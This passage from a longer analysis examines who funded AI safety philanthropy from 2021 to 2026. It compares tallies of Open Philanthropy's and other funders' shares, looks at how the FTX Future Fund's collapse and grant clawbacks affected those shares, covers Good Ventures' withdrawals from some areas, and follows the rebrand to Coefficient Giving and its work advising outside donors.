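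### The largest funder in 2021

McAleese's chart of AI safety funding leaves out the $665 million gift. Under "Other", it includes $25 million for FLI, the size of the announced grants programme, and about $15 million for MIRI. McAleese notes the omission without giving a reason, but it makes sense because his chart adds up grants to people who do the work, and Buterin's gift was capital for an organisation that would make grants later. Nobody counts the money that Moskovitz and Tuna put into Good Ventures as AI safety funding until Open Philanthropy grants it. Treating FLI the same way means counting the grants it makes each year.

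The choice determines which funder was the largest in 2021. The table below shows by how much, using annual averages for the regular funders because McAleese's text gives their totals for longer periods. Subtracting $46 million for 2023 from his $336 million total for Open Philanthropy since 2017 leaves an average of $48 million a year for 2017 to 2022. The same method gives about $6 million a year for SFF and $1 million for the LTFF. The two gifts to MIRI add $19.6 million.

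| How the compiler counts the FLI gift | Total ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share | Buterin's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 74.6 | 64% | 5% |
| Counts the $25 million programme | 99.6 | 48% | 29% |
| Counts the $391.5 million left after losses | 466.1 | 10% | 85% |
| Counts the full $665.9 million | 740.5 | 6% | 90% |

Open Philanthropy probably gave more than the average in 2021, since McAleese recorded the whole CHAI grant in that year. If it gave $80 million, its share would be 75% without the FLI gift, 61% with the $25 million programme and 10% with the full gift. Buterin would still be ahead of Open Philanthropy only if the full or reduced gift is counted.

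The EA-linked share changes in the same way. It is 74% in the first row and 7% in the last if Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF count as EA-linked but Buterin and the anonymous donor do not. Whether Buterin should count as EA-linked is a separate question of definition.

The first two rows best show who paid for AI safety work in 2021. The $25 million is still too high for one year of AI safety funding, because it covered several years and several kinds of risk. FLI's actual AI grants that year were close to zero, so Open Philanthropy's share was closer to 64% than 48%.

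### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had said for years that he meant to earn a fortune and give it away on effective altruist principles. The FTX Future Fund, launched on 28 February 2022, was his main way of giving it away. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, advised the fund, so both the donor and the grantmaker were linked to EA.

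When the FTX Future Fund launched, its staff said they planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle give up to $1 billion. By the end of June they had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments in areas that included AI, pandemics and the effective altruism movement. About $20 million of this, or 15%, was for AI safety. At the same proportion, giving $100 million a year would provide $15 million for AI safety, and giving $1 billion would provide roughly $150 million, three times Open Philanthropy's average.

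The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, after FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money and the company could not pay them. In their resignation letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

McAleese estimates that the fund committed about $20 million to AI safety from February to June and, based on its grants database, about $32 million from February to August. He left out everything after 1 August, so the additional $12 million would have to fall almost entirely in July, even though the fund committed only about $5 million a month from March to June. More likely, some spring grants appeared in the database late, or he classed more of them as AI safety than the fund's staff had.

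His largest example was $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit, to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. Other grants included:

- $1.5 million for Lionel Levine at Cornell University, for theoretical research on alignment.
- $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars programme, which taught students about safety in machine learning.
- $250,000 for AI Impacts, to survey researchers on when AI will exceed human performance.

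Ought received 16% of the $32 million. Classifying its product, Elicit, as a general research tool rather than AI safety work would reduce the total to $27 million.

McAleese stopped his count of the fund's grants at 1 August 2022 to be safe, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and, as he understood it, many donations made after 11 August had to be returned. He warned that his $32 million figure could be too high if the fund never paid many of the grants.

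### How the bankruptcy reached the grants

The August date looks like it comes from section 547 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt company recover money it paid to a creditor in the 90 days before filing, so that the creditor does not do better than the others. Ninety days before the 11 November filing is 13 August. But that rule covers payments of existing debts, and a charitable grant usually does not repay a debt.

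Section 548 was the greater danger to FTX's grantees. It lets a bankrupt company recover payments from the two years before its bankruptcy if it made them to cheat its creditors. Whatever its intent, the company can also recover a payment if it was insolvent, or became so through the payment, and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A gift almost by definition brings in less than that. The law protects many ordinary donations to charity, but only those from natural persons, not companies or foundations. A recipient that acted in good faith can keep money to the extent that it gave something of value in exchange. A research group might argue that the work it promised was such value, though a contractor could argue this more easily than a charity with an unrestricted grant.

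The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so it paid all its grants within the two years before FTX's bankruptcy. McAleese's cut-off therefore does not show which grants were at risk of recovery. The FTX estate (the company in bankruptcy, which gathers assets to repay creditors) could pursue a grant paid in April as well as one paid in September. It had until November 2024 to bring such claims in court.

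The estate asked recipients of FTX donations to return them voluntarily in December 2022. It added that giving an equal amount to some other charity would not protect them. The documented cases differ in how the money came back:

- The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, decided in late 2022 to return a $1.25 million grant. Its staff thought the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors.
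- The Effective Ventures charities in Britain and the United States agreed in December 2023 to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX bodies in 2022. They were the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and EA Funds, so most of this was not AI safety money.
- In October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to demand documents from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said the center had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022.

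The Effective Ventures settlement covered the whole year, which is the clearest evidence against treating the August date as a legal boundary. The Center for AI Safety received payments both before and after that date, so McAleese's total would include only some of them.

The fund announced at least $32 million in AI safety grants, and more if grants after 1 August are counted. It paid out less than that, by an unknown amount, because it left some promises unpaid when it collapsed. Grantees kept less still. The Alignment Research Center kept nothing, and if other grantees settled on the same terms as Effective Ventures, the total kept would be close to zero. No public account adds up the settlements by cause, so $32 million is best read as an upper estimate of what the fund's grants up to August contributed to AI safety.

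Returned grants also affect tallies. A nonprofit that has already spent its grant on salaries must repay it with other donors' money. If that money came from Open Philanthropy or Tallinn, a tally will count it as AI safety funding even though it went to FTX's creditors, because funders' databases list grants but not grantees' later repayments.

### What the loss did to the share

Based on the same averages as for 2021, the three regular funders gave about $55 million in 2022, and the Future Fund added $32 million. The amount from outside the movement is unknown, so the table shows results for two assumed values. It counts SFF as EA-linked and compares 2022 as McAleese recorded it with 2022 without the Future Fund.

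| | $10 million from outside | $30 million from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund's share | 33% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy's share, with the Future Fund | 49% | 41% |
| Open Philanthropy's share, without it | 74% | 56% |
| EA-linked share, with the Future Fund | 90% | 74% |
| EA-linked share, without it | 85% | 65% |

Without the fund, the EA-linked share is 5 to 9 percentage points lower and Open Philanthropy's share is 15 to 25 points higher. FTX's money came from inside the movement, so losing it reduced both EA-linked funding and total funding. The main effect was to concentrate funding in Open Philanthropy. For a few months before the fund closed in November 2022, an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could go to a second large funder with its own staff and views.

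These results depend on the assumed $48 million for Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy gave $80 million and funders outside effective altruism gave $10 million, the Future Fund's share falls to 25%. Removing the fund then raises Open Philanthropy's share from 62% to 82%, but lowers the EA-linked share only from 92% to 90%. With McAleese's lower figure of $20 million for the Future Fund and the original $48 million average for Open Philanthropy, the fund's share is 24%.

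Tallinn supplied the largest visible replacement for the Future Fund's money. SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, compared with roughly $18 million to all causes in 2022. Its AI safety giving therefore rose by at least about $12 million, and by about $24 million if its 2022 spending on AI was near its earlier average. That would replace between 38% and 75% of the Future Fund's $32 million. The increase may not have been a response to the collapse, since Tallinn's interest in AI policy was also growing in 2023.

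In November 2022, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees but paused most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which included AI, while it reconsidered how selective to be. It gave $46 million for AI safety in 2023, slightly less than its annual average over the previous six years. That total does not suggest that it made up for the Future Fund's money, though it may have rescued particular projects.

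Smaller projects had fewer sources of funding. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants that met its standard, because its managers were unsure how much money they would have. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Because the two organisations were trying to separate, Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. Two-thirds of any money raised this way would still come from Open Philanthropy.

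## 2023 and 2024: counts that put one funder above half

McAleese published the first version of his overview in July 2023, eight months after the Future Fund closed. He wanted to help people looking for money to work on AI safety. Unlike Farquhar, who had started with the organisations that spent the money, McAleese started with the funders, so his figures show each funder's share of the total.

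### How McAleese counted

McAleese added up each year's AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and the other major funds, leaving out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF. SFF has also given money to the LTFF, but McAleese doesn't mention subtracting those gifts, so a little of Tallinn's money may be counted twice.

For 2023 he put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at $46 million, SFF's at $30 million and the LTFF's at $4.3 million. Of that $80.3 million total, Open Philanthropy gave 57% (46 ÷ 80.3), SFF 37% and the LTFF 5%.

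Open Philanthropy supplied a much larger share of the total before 2023. Subtracting the 2023 figures from McAleese's running totals gives 2017 to 2022 totals of $290 million for Open Philanthropy, $23 million for SFF and about $6 million for the LTFF. Adding the Future Fund's $32 million puts Open Philanthropy's share at 83% (290 ÷ 351).

In 2023 a reader of the overview posted a list of yearly totals while checking how McAleese had smoothed his trend line.

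| Year | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 43.2 |
| 2018 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 63.8 |
| 2020 | 19.6 |
| 2021 | 90.8 |
| 2022 | 118.7 |

The list has no fund names, but it probably covers all four funds, because its six yearly totals add up to $340 million, close to the $351 million above. The 2018 total is tiny because Open Philanthropy had just made its three-year grant to OpenAI, and the 2019 total is large because of CSET.

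Subtracting the Future Fund's $32 million from the 2022 total leaves about $87 million. SFF gave at most $18 million of that, and perhaps as little as $6 million, so Open Philanthropy probably gave between $68 million and $80 million, or 57% to 67% of the year's total. Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving then fell by between 32% and 43% in 2023. Its share fell much less, if at all, because FTX's collapse had ended the Future Fund's giving.

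Staffing explains part of the fall. Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, wrote in September 2023 that she was its only grantmaker focused mainly on that work and that all its AI teams were short of people. In the first version of his overview, McAleese expected Open Philanthropy to give $50 million that year. Two other writers who reviewed the funding landscape that autumn found about $36 million in public grants from January to July and thought the year would end closer to $60 million. That total would have made Open Philanthropy's share 64% (60 ÷ 94.3). They did not count grants from its programme for bringing people into the field, so their figure and McAleese's may not cover the same grants.

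### How firm the 57% is

If the count missed $11.7 million from other funders, the total would be $92 million and Open Philanthropy's share would be half. The table shows several ways of counting 2023.

| How the compiler counts 2023 | Open Philanthropy ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's three funds | 46 | 80.3 | 57% |
| Credits Open Philanthropy with two-thirds of its $3.1 million gift to the LTFF | 48.1 | 80.3 | 60% |
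| Treats all of SFF's grants as AI safety | 46 | 92.6 | 50% |
| Adds two new funders, Manifund and the Foresight Institute | 46 | 83.4 | 55% |
| Adds those two, Longview and the Future of Life Institute | 46 | 102.6 | 45% |

The second row assumes that McAleese's $46 million already leaves out the gift to the LTFF, as his chart does. The third uses about $42 million for SFF, roughly $21 million in each half of the year.

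The share in the last row is almost certainly too low, because its total includes $10 million for Longview and $9.2 million for the Future of Life Institute, which both also fund work on other subjects. When a reader asked why Longview was missing, McAleese replied that it was a smaller funder and that much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, so adding it in full would count some of Good Ventures' money twice. A share between 50% and 60% fits the evidence best, although it is a close call whether the share was above half in 2023.

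The autumn 2023 review also listed five grantmaking bodies that had started that year: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund, the Nonlinear Network and Meta Charity Funders. It gave no figure for the Nonlinear Network. The other four together planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million, including $5 million from Lightspeed. Tallinn was Lightspeed's main donor, and McAleese's SFF figure already included his money, so the new bodies added far more places to apply than new donors. Lightspeed received about 600 applications asking for roughly $150 million, thirty times its planned budget.

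The tally cannot show how much AI safety money came from outside effective altruism, because McAleese set out to study EA funds and the leading AI companies. If SFF counts as EA-linked, the EA-linked share of his three funds is 100%, as it would be for the same list in any year. If SFF does not count, the share is 63% (50.3 ÷ 80.3). Neither percentage accounts for foundations that were not on the list. McAleese estimated company and university spending separately and left both out of the chart.

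### Todd's two percentages

In December 2024, Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (Todd, 2024) that Good Ventures provided more than 50% of philanthropic AI safety funding, excluding government and company money. He also wrote that organisations that could get Good Ventures' money often received 80% of their funding from it.

Todd had just served as a recommender in SFF's 2024 grant round, where he assessed applicants and saw which were short of money. He was giving his own view, not SFF's or Tallinn's, and he does not show a calculation for either percentage. The first agrees with McAleese's 57%, but it may not be independent evidence, since Todd could have drawn on the same grant databases. The second is his impression of many organisations' budgets, and no public dataset exists to check it against.

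One of the two percentages is Good Ventures' share of the whole field's funding, and the other is its share of the budgets of organisations it is willing to fund. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, of which $70 million goes to organisations that Good Ventures is willing to fund and $30 million goes to organisations that it does not fund. If Good Ventures supplies 80% of the $70 million, or $56 million, it supplies 56% of the field's money.

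An organisation's survival depends more on its own percentage than on the field's. If it gets 80% of its income from Good Ventures and loses that grant, its other donors would have to give five times as much to keep its budget level. The field's percentage is more useful for judging how far one donor's preferences shape the whole subject.

In a third estimate, Todd guessed that many organisations that Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. A Good Ventures share only slightly above half would leave them more than 40%, so either Good Ventures supplied closer to 75% of the total, or some of the other donors would not fund these organisations either. Todd does not say which he meant. He also estimated that these organisations had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in the SFF round.

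### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Todd wrote his post partly because Good Ventures had narrowed its giving that year. Good Ventures announced in a statement, shared by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, in June 2024, that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that it was leaving because its leaders had limited time and energy, that it had made the decision itself rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

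Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, apologised to the grantees for the surprise but did not list the sub-causes. Todd later drew up his own list of the AI-related work that had lost its funding:

- think tanks that lean Republican, such as the Foundation for American Innovation;
- questions that would remain after the alignment problem was solved, such as whether digital minds can be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth;
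- the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning and AI risk, including MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong;
- outreach to high school students.

Todd listed separately some other work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, at the time. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and foundations cannot pay for political campaigns. Open Philanthropy funded technical research nonprofits, but he thought it gave them too little because it had struggled to hire grantmakers.

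Moskovitz explained his reasons in the discussion under Berger's post. He said that each new area took his attention and energy as well as money, and that he felt responsible for what grantees did. He thought work on digital minds encouraged people to see concerns about AI safety as concerns about machines becoming conscious. He did not think the work was worthless and hoped another donor would pay for it.

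Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, objected that Good Ventures had not really cut the number of its priorities. He called the new policy a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions, since Lightcone worked on AI safety and still could not get a grant. Moskovitz partly agreed. He said he could not know every grantee and had needed "broad strokes" to reduce the areas that were causing problems.

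They also argued about why the field had so few donors. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which he had hoped would bring in more funders. Another commenter doubted that Open Philanthropy's support would have made such programmes more independent, since Tallinn was already willing to pay for them. Moskovitz wrote that he regretted the lost time and also wanted more donors in the field. He recalled that FTX had made it feel as if this was happening, and that he became fixated on the problem after FTX disappeared.

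The withdrawals could have changed Good Ventures' share of the field only slightly. If they came to the full 10% of an AI budget of $46 million, Good Ventures stopped giving at most $4.6 million. The effect on the 57% depends on what happened to that money:

| What happened to the $4.6 million | Open Philanthropy ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures moved it to other AI safety work | 46 | 80.3 | 57% |
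| Good Ventures withdrew it and nobody replaced it | 41.4 | 75.7 | 55% |
| Good Ventures withdrew it and other donors replaced all of it | 41.4 | 80.3 | 52% |

The first row is probably nearest to what happened, because Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing areas. Moskovitz added that AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' attention at the time. The share could therefore stay the same while particular organisations lost most of their income. Some of the work that lost funding, such as research on digital sentience, may not count as AI safety in the narrow sense, and a count that left it out would not show the withdrawal.

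SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in its 2024 round but gave more than $19 million, an increase Todd attributed to the number of good opportunities. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it by late 2024, and SFF gave it $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million.

People disagree about how much of the funding other donors replaced. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that other donors rejected most of the grants to right-of-centre groups that Open Philanthropy referred to them. The commenter thought this caused a large loss of funding and discouraged people from starting such groups. If the commenter is right, the second row of the table describes that part of the field better than the third.

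### Counts of effective altruist money as a whole

The historical EA funding data, a series of posts on the same forum, covers every cause that effective altruists support. One volunteer compiled it in 2022, and another updated it in 2025 because he could not find a more recent summary. It totals grants by year and cause in inflation-adjusted dollars, and counts only once any gift that would otherwise appear under both Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

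The updated series first seemed to show that effective altruist giving had declined steadily since 2022, but the compiler added more data and withdrew that conclusion after readers pointed out that several funders were missing, including Longview and Founders Pledge. One reader's comparison found that giving to long-term causes, which include AI and pandemics, fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. A separate comparison of 2023 and 2024 that included more funders found an increase, mostly from Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

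McAleese's chart of AI safety money has no separate figure for these funders. If adding them can turn a fall in total giving into a rise, it can also lower Open Philanthropy's share, even if Open Philanthropy gives just as much.

The compiler also made a quick breakdown of long-term giving, which showed more money going to AI than in the previous five years or so and about the same amount going to other long-term work. The breakdown used only Open Philanthropy's grants, so it cannot show whether the AI safety field's dependence on Open Philanthropy was rising or falling.

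For 2024 and 2025 he raised Open Philanthropy's figures to include grants it had not yet published or never would, and warned that the results were not comparable with earlier years. Open Philanthropy's share jumps between McAleese's 2023 figure and this 2024 figure partly because the method changed.

One commenter raised the deeper problem that "EA funder" is not a yes-or-no category, since many kinds of foundations give to charities that effective altruists admire. He thought that most of these charities' money might come from funders outside the count, and suggested starting from the charities' income instead. The compiler had considered this but found the income data much harder to get than he had expected. The series shows how effective altruist funders divide their money between causes, but not their share of the funding for any one cause, because it has no figure for everyone else's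 giving.

### The missing total for 2024

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, according to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. About $25 million went to tests of what AI agents can do. The $50 million excludes governance and the programme that trains people for the field, so it is a minimum for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving that year. Berger thought the technical spending had been too slow, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants.

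Open Philanthropy's share is 68% (50 ÷ 74) if its $50 million is counted with SFF's $19 million and the $5 million that McAleese expected from the LTFF. However, *Longtermist Funders*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, puts Tallinn's giving in 2024 at $51 million, with 86% of it for AI safety. If that is right, and all of that AI safety money replaces the SFF figure, the share falls to 51% (50 ÷ 98.9). Including Open Philanthropy's governance grants would raise both percentages, and including funders outside the list would lower them.

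Good Ventures was also no longer Open Philanthropy's only source of money. Other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and its grants database generally leaves their money out. A tally built on the database therefore roughly measures what Good Ventures gave, and understates how much money Open Philanthropy influenced. If the 15% also held for AI safety in 2023, Open Philanthropy would have directed about $54 million, not $46 million. That would be 61% of all the money counted (54.1 ÷ 88.4), while Good Ventures would have supplied 52%. The difference between the two shares was probably smaller, because the 15% covers all causes, including a fund against lead poisoning that had raised $104 million.

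A later estimate by the same organisation implies a far larger field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic funding for limiting climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, six to nine times McAleese's total for 2023. The field grew in 2024, but not by that much. The article does not list the funders it counts, so the larger total may reflect a wider definition of the field, grants missing from public databases, or both. If Good Ventures supplied more than half of this total, as Todd claimed it did for the field, it gave more than $225 million in 2024. The $50 million figure for technical research neither confirms this nor rules it out.

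### Two figures without a clear source

Open Philanthropy is also said to supply "about 60% of external funding" for AI safety and to have given $63.6 million in 2024.

*Longtermist Funders* repeats the 60% beside McAleese's $336 million but cites no source for it and does not define "external", which presumably excludes what AI companies spend on their own researchers. A table on the same page instead lists Coefficient Giving at $65 million a year, with a share of about 55%. The table's total is $120 million to $150 million, so the share should be 43% to 54%, and the 55% fits only the low end of that total.

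The 60% could be rounded from McAleese's 57%. It could also come from crediting Open Philanthropy with the money it gave to the LTFF, which produces 60% for 2023. Both explanations are guesses, and under either one the figure would cover one year and three funds, not all external funding.

No primary source has turned up for the $63.6 million either. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* mentions Open Philanthropy's $50 million for technical research alongside "secondary analyses", including McAleese's overview. The $63.6 million may come from the data behind McAleese's chart, which covers 2024, but his text gives no total for Open Philanthropy that year. The $65 million in the wiki's table may be the same figure rounded up.

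The two figures do not agree well. If $63.6 million were 60% of the total, the total would be $106 million, which is below the wiki's range. $63.6 million is 42% to 53% of the totals in that range.

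## November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and invites other donors

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, largely because its leaders wanted outside funding to grow. The renaming itself did not change the funding, but gifts from new donors without ties to effective altruism could change the EA-linked share of AI safety philanthropy.

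### What changed and what stayed the same

According to Coefficient Giving, many outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, which its staff thought was no longer quite accurate. Some journalists thought it was part of OpenAI, and some applicants confused it with George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The word "open" had also stood for an unusual degree of transparency. Staff once published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they stopped as the organisation grew. The leaders began to debate a new name in February 2025 and chose "Coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with.

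Berger gave a broader reason in Coefficient Giving's essay on the change. Wealthy people often told his staff that they did not give more because they doubted they could find outstanding projects, and he hoped to make the search easier. He told Vox, in an interview reposted as QOSHE's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), that working with other donors had been the plan from the start. The organisation had spent its first decade increasing its giving towards the pace Tuna and Moskovitz needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, and was now close enough to that pace to work for others too.

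The main practical change was that internal programmes became funds that several donors can join. Each fund has its own page listing the contributors who agree to be named, and its own set of featured grants in place of one central database.

People estimating AI safety funding now have to sort more grants, because Coefficient Giving split its programme for bringing people into the field between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund also pays for effective altruist community projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses the public grants of both funds. Counting only the Navigating Transformative AI Fund would miss some of the training and community work that supports AI safety, while counting both in full would include work on other risks.

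The mission, the method for choosing causes and the partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same. Aaron Gertler, who announced the change for Coefficient Giving on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving and that the team that brings people into the field had the same members and structure as before. But several long-serving staff who worked on AI strategy, including Cotra, left during 2025. Berger mentions their departures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) without linking them to the renaming.

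### The outside money

Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and had more than doubled that amount for 2025 by the day of the announcement. Berger's letter gives the 2025 total as over $200 million. A later job advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, gives it as over $250 million, alongside over $900 million from Good Ventures. By the advertisement's figures, outside donors supplied about 22% of the money (250 ÷ 1,150), up from 15% the year before.

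Much of this money had probably been promised but not yet paid when Coefficient Giving counted it. Coefficient Giving says it "directed" the funds, but Forbes India describes the 2025 money as commitments, from donors including Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page. These donors helped start two large pooled funds. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works against lead poisoning in poorer countries, had $125 million from twelve partners and had paid out $40 million by late 2025. The Abundance & Growth Fund has $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

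No published figure shows how much of the outside money went to AI safety, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), an Associated Press interview in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. If "mostly" means more than half, all other causes together received less than about $150 million. Part of that went to economic growth, and if outside donors put up half of the Abundance & Growth Fund, less than about $90 million remains for AI safety, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else.

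In October 2025 the organisation was advising more than 20 individuals who gave "significant amounts" to AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving, and it invited enquiries from anyone planning to give at least $250,000 a year. Twenty donors at that level would give $5 million a year, which is a rough lower figure, so the true sum for 2025 is probably between $5 million and $90 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that the organisation's AI commitments that year were $351 million, about four times the top of that range.

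### Why AI donors get advice instead of a pooled fund

A donor who wants to reduce lead poisoning can put money into a common pot and let Coefficient Giving's staff spend it. The staff who work with AI donors mostly suggest grants, and the donors then make those grants themselves. This continued after the AI programme became a fund. A job advertisement from March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, calls the work advice and "not fundraising for Coefficient's own vehicles". (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which here means mainly AI and biosecurity.)

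According to the October 2025 article, it matters who funds policy work. A right-of-centre think tank has more influence if others recognise its donors as right of centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Pooling would remove that advantage, because the think tank's money would come from Coefficient Giving. Outside donors can also support projects that Good Ventures declines, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy.

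Independent judgement was another reason. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted they had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. They were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate pooled fund, was already funding some of it. A pool run by the same grantmakers would probably have made the same mistake with more money.

Coefficient Giving sends advised donors a list of suggested grants every quarter or year and helps them judge proposals. It also refers some of them to pooled funds that others run, including Longview's. Their gifts may therefore appear in another fund's records or in none. A tally is more likely to miss $1 million given to an AI policy group on Coefficient Giving's advice than $1 million given to its lead fund.

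### How a limit on one donor creates a match

Many of the organisation's leading AI grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. This creates what the article calls an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder allows Good Ventures to give about $1 more.

Suppose an AI policy group will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. Its plans would cost $6 million a year, and other donors give it $2 million. Good Ventures is willing to fund the rest, but the group's limit caps the grant at $2 million, so the budget is $4 million. If a new donor gives $500,000, Good Ventures can raise its grant to $2.5 million, and the budget grows by $1 million to $5 million.

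If a grantee limits Good Ventures to a fraction *c* of its income, each outside dollar allows a match of up to *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars from Good Ventures.

| Largest part the grantee accepts from Good Ventures | Good Ventures money unlocked by $1 from others |
|---|---|
| 33% | $0.50 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 60% | $1.50 |
| 80% | $4.00 |

The match of about $1 implies a limit close to 50%. Todd's impression in 2024 was that organisations that could get Good Ventures' money often relied on it for 80% of their funding. A group with $4 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others would need another $3 million from others to reach 50% without losing any of its grant. Such a group would start above the limit and may have to turn down money or wait years to meet it.

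The match exists only while the limit stops Good Ventures from giving the group more. If Good Ventures had already decided to give less than the limit allows, a new donor's gift does not increase its grant. If the group has all the money it can use, Good Ventures can cut its grant by the amount of the new gift and spend the savings elsewhere. The organisation has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

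Even a working match adds less than it seems to, because Good Ventures would have spent its matching dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar does *v* times as much good at the policy group as in the last grant that Good Ventures would otherwise make. An outside dollar then brings $2 to the group and takes $1 from that other grant, a net gain of 2*v* − 1. If the group is no better than the alternative (*v* = 1), the gain is 1, the same as for an unmatched gift. According to the October article, outside donors can usually find AI projects that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. For the match alone to produce that advantage, the group would have to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the alternative. The article, which was written to attract donors, attributes some of the advantage to projects that Good Ventures will not fund, and it gives no calculation for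 the range.

Matching can also slow the fall in Good Ventures' share of the field. In a hypothetical $100 million field where Good Ventures supplies $60 million, an extra $10 million from new donors alone would cut its share from 60% to 55% (60 ÷ 110). If those gifts unlocked another $10 million from Good Ventures, its share would fall only to 58% (70 ÷ 120). If Good Ventures took the matching money from its other AI grants, its share would still fall to 55%, although the money would be spread differently between organisations.

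### The advisory practice in 2026

Coefficient Giving has not published how much outside donors gave to AI safety in 2026. Its September 2026 account of its AI work gives only totals that combine Good Ventures' money with everyone else's. By March 2026, the team advising on catastrophic risks was working with more than two dozen donors and expected eventually to advise on hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding a year. That count includes biosecurity, while the earlier count of more than 20 covered only AI safety, so comparing them does not show how fast the number of AI donors grew.

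The advisory staff grew faster than the published evidence of AI gifts. The partnerships team went from two people to ten during 2025 and to around a dozen by spring 2026. Coefficient Giving then advertised for someone to build a practice giving the very largest new donors the kind of dedicated help that Tuna and Moskovitz had at the start. The long-term goal was more than $1 billion a year from donors other than Good Ventures, over four times the 2025 sum, and the advertisement listed AI safety and biosecurity as a key part of the job. Coefficient Giving announced on 30 September 2026 that Joe Huston had taken the post.

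The new pooled funds of 2026 were for global health. *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million*, a press release from May, announced a fund for vaccines against Strep A, a bacterium that can cause fatal heart disease. The fund started with just over $140 million from Good Ventures, Southworth and others. In September, Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with falling health aid, backed by Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Good Ventures contributes to both funds, so only part of their value counts as outside money.

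Outside donors may also have trouble maintaining their 22% share of Coefficient Giving's total. Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. To keep their share, outside donors would have to give about $435 million, 74% more than the $250 million they gave in 2025.

### Whether "EA money" still describes it

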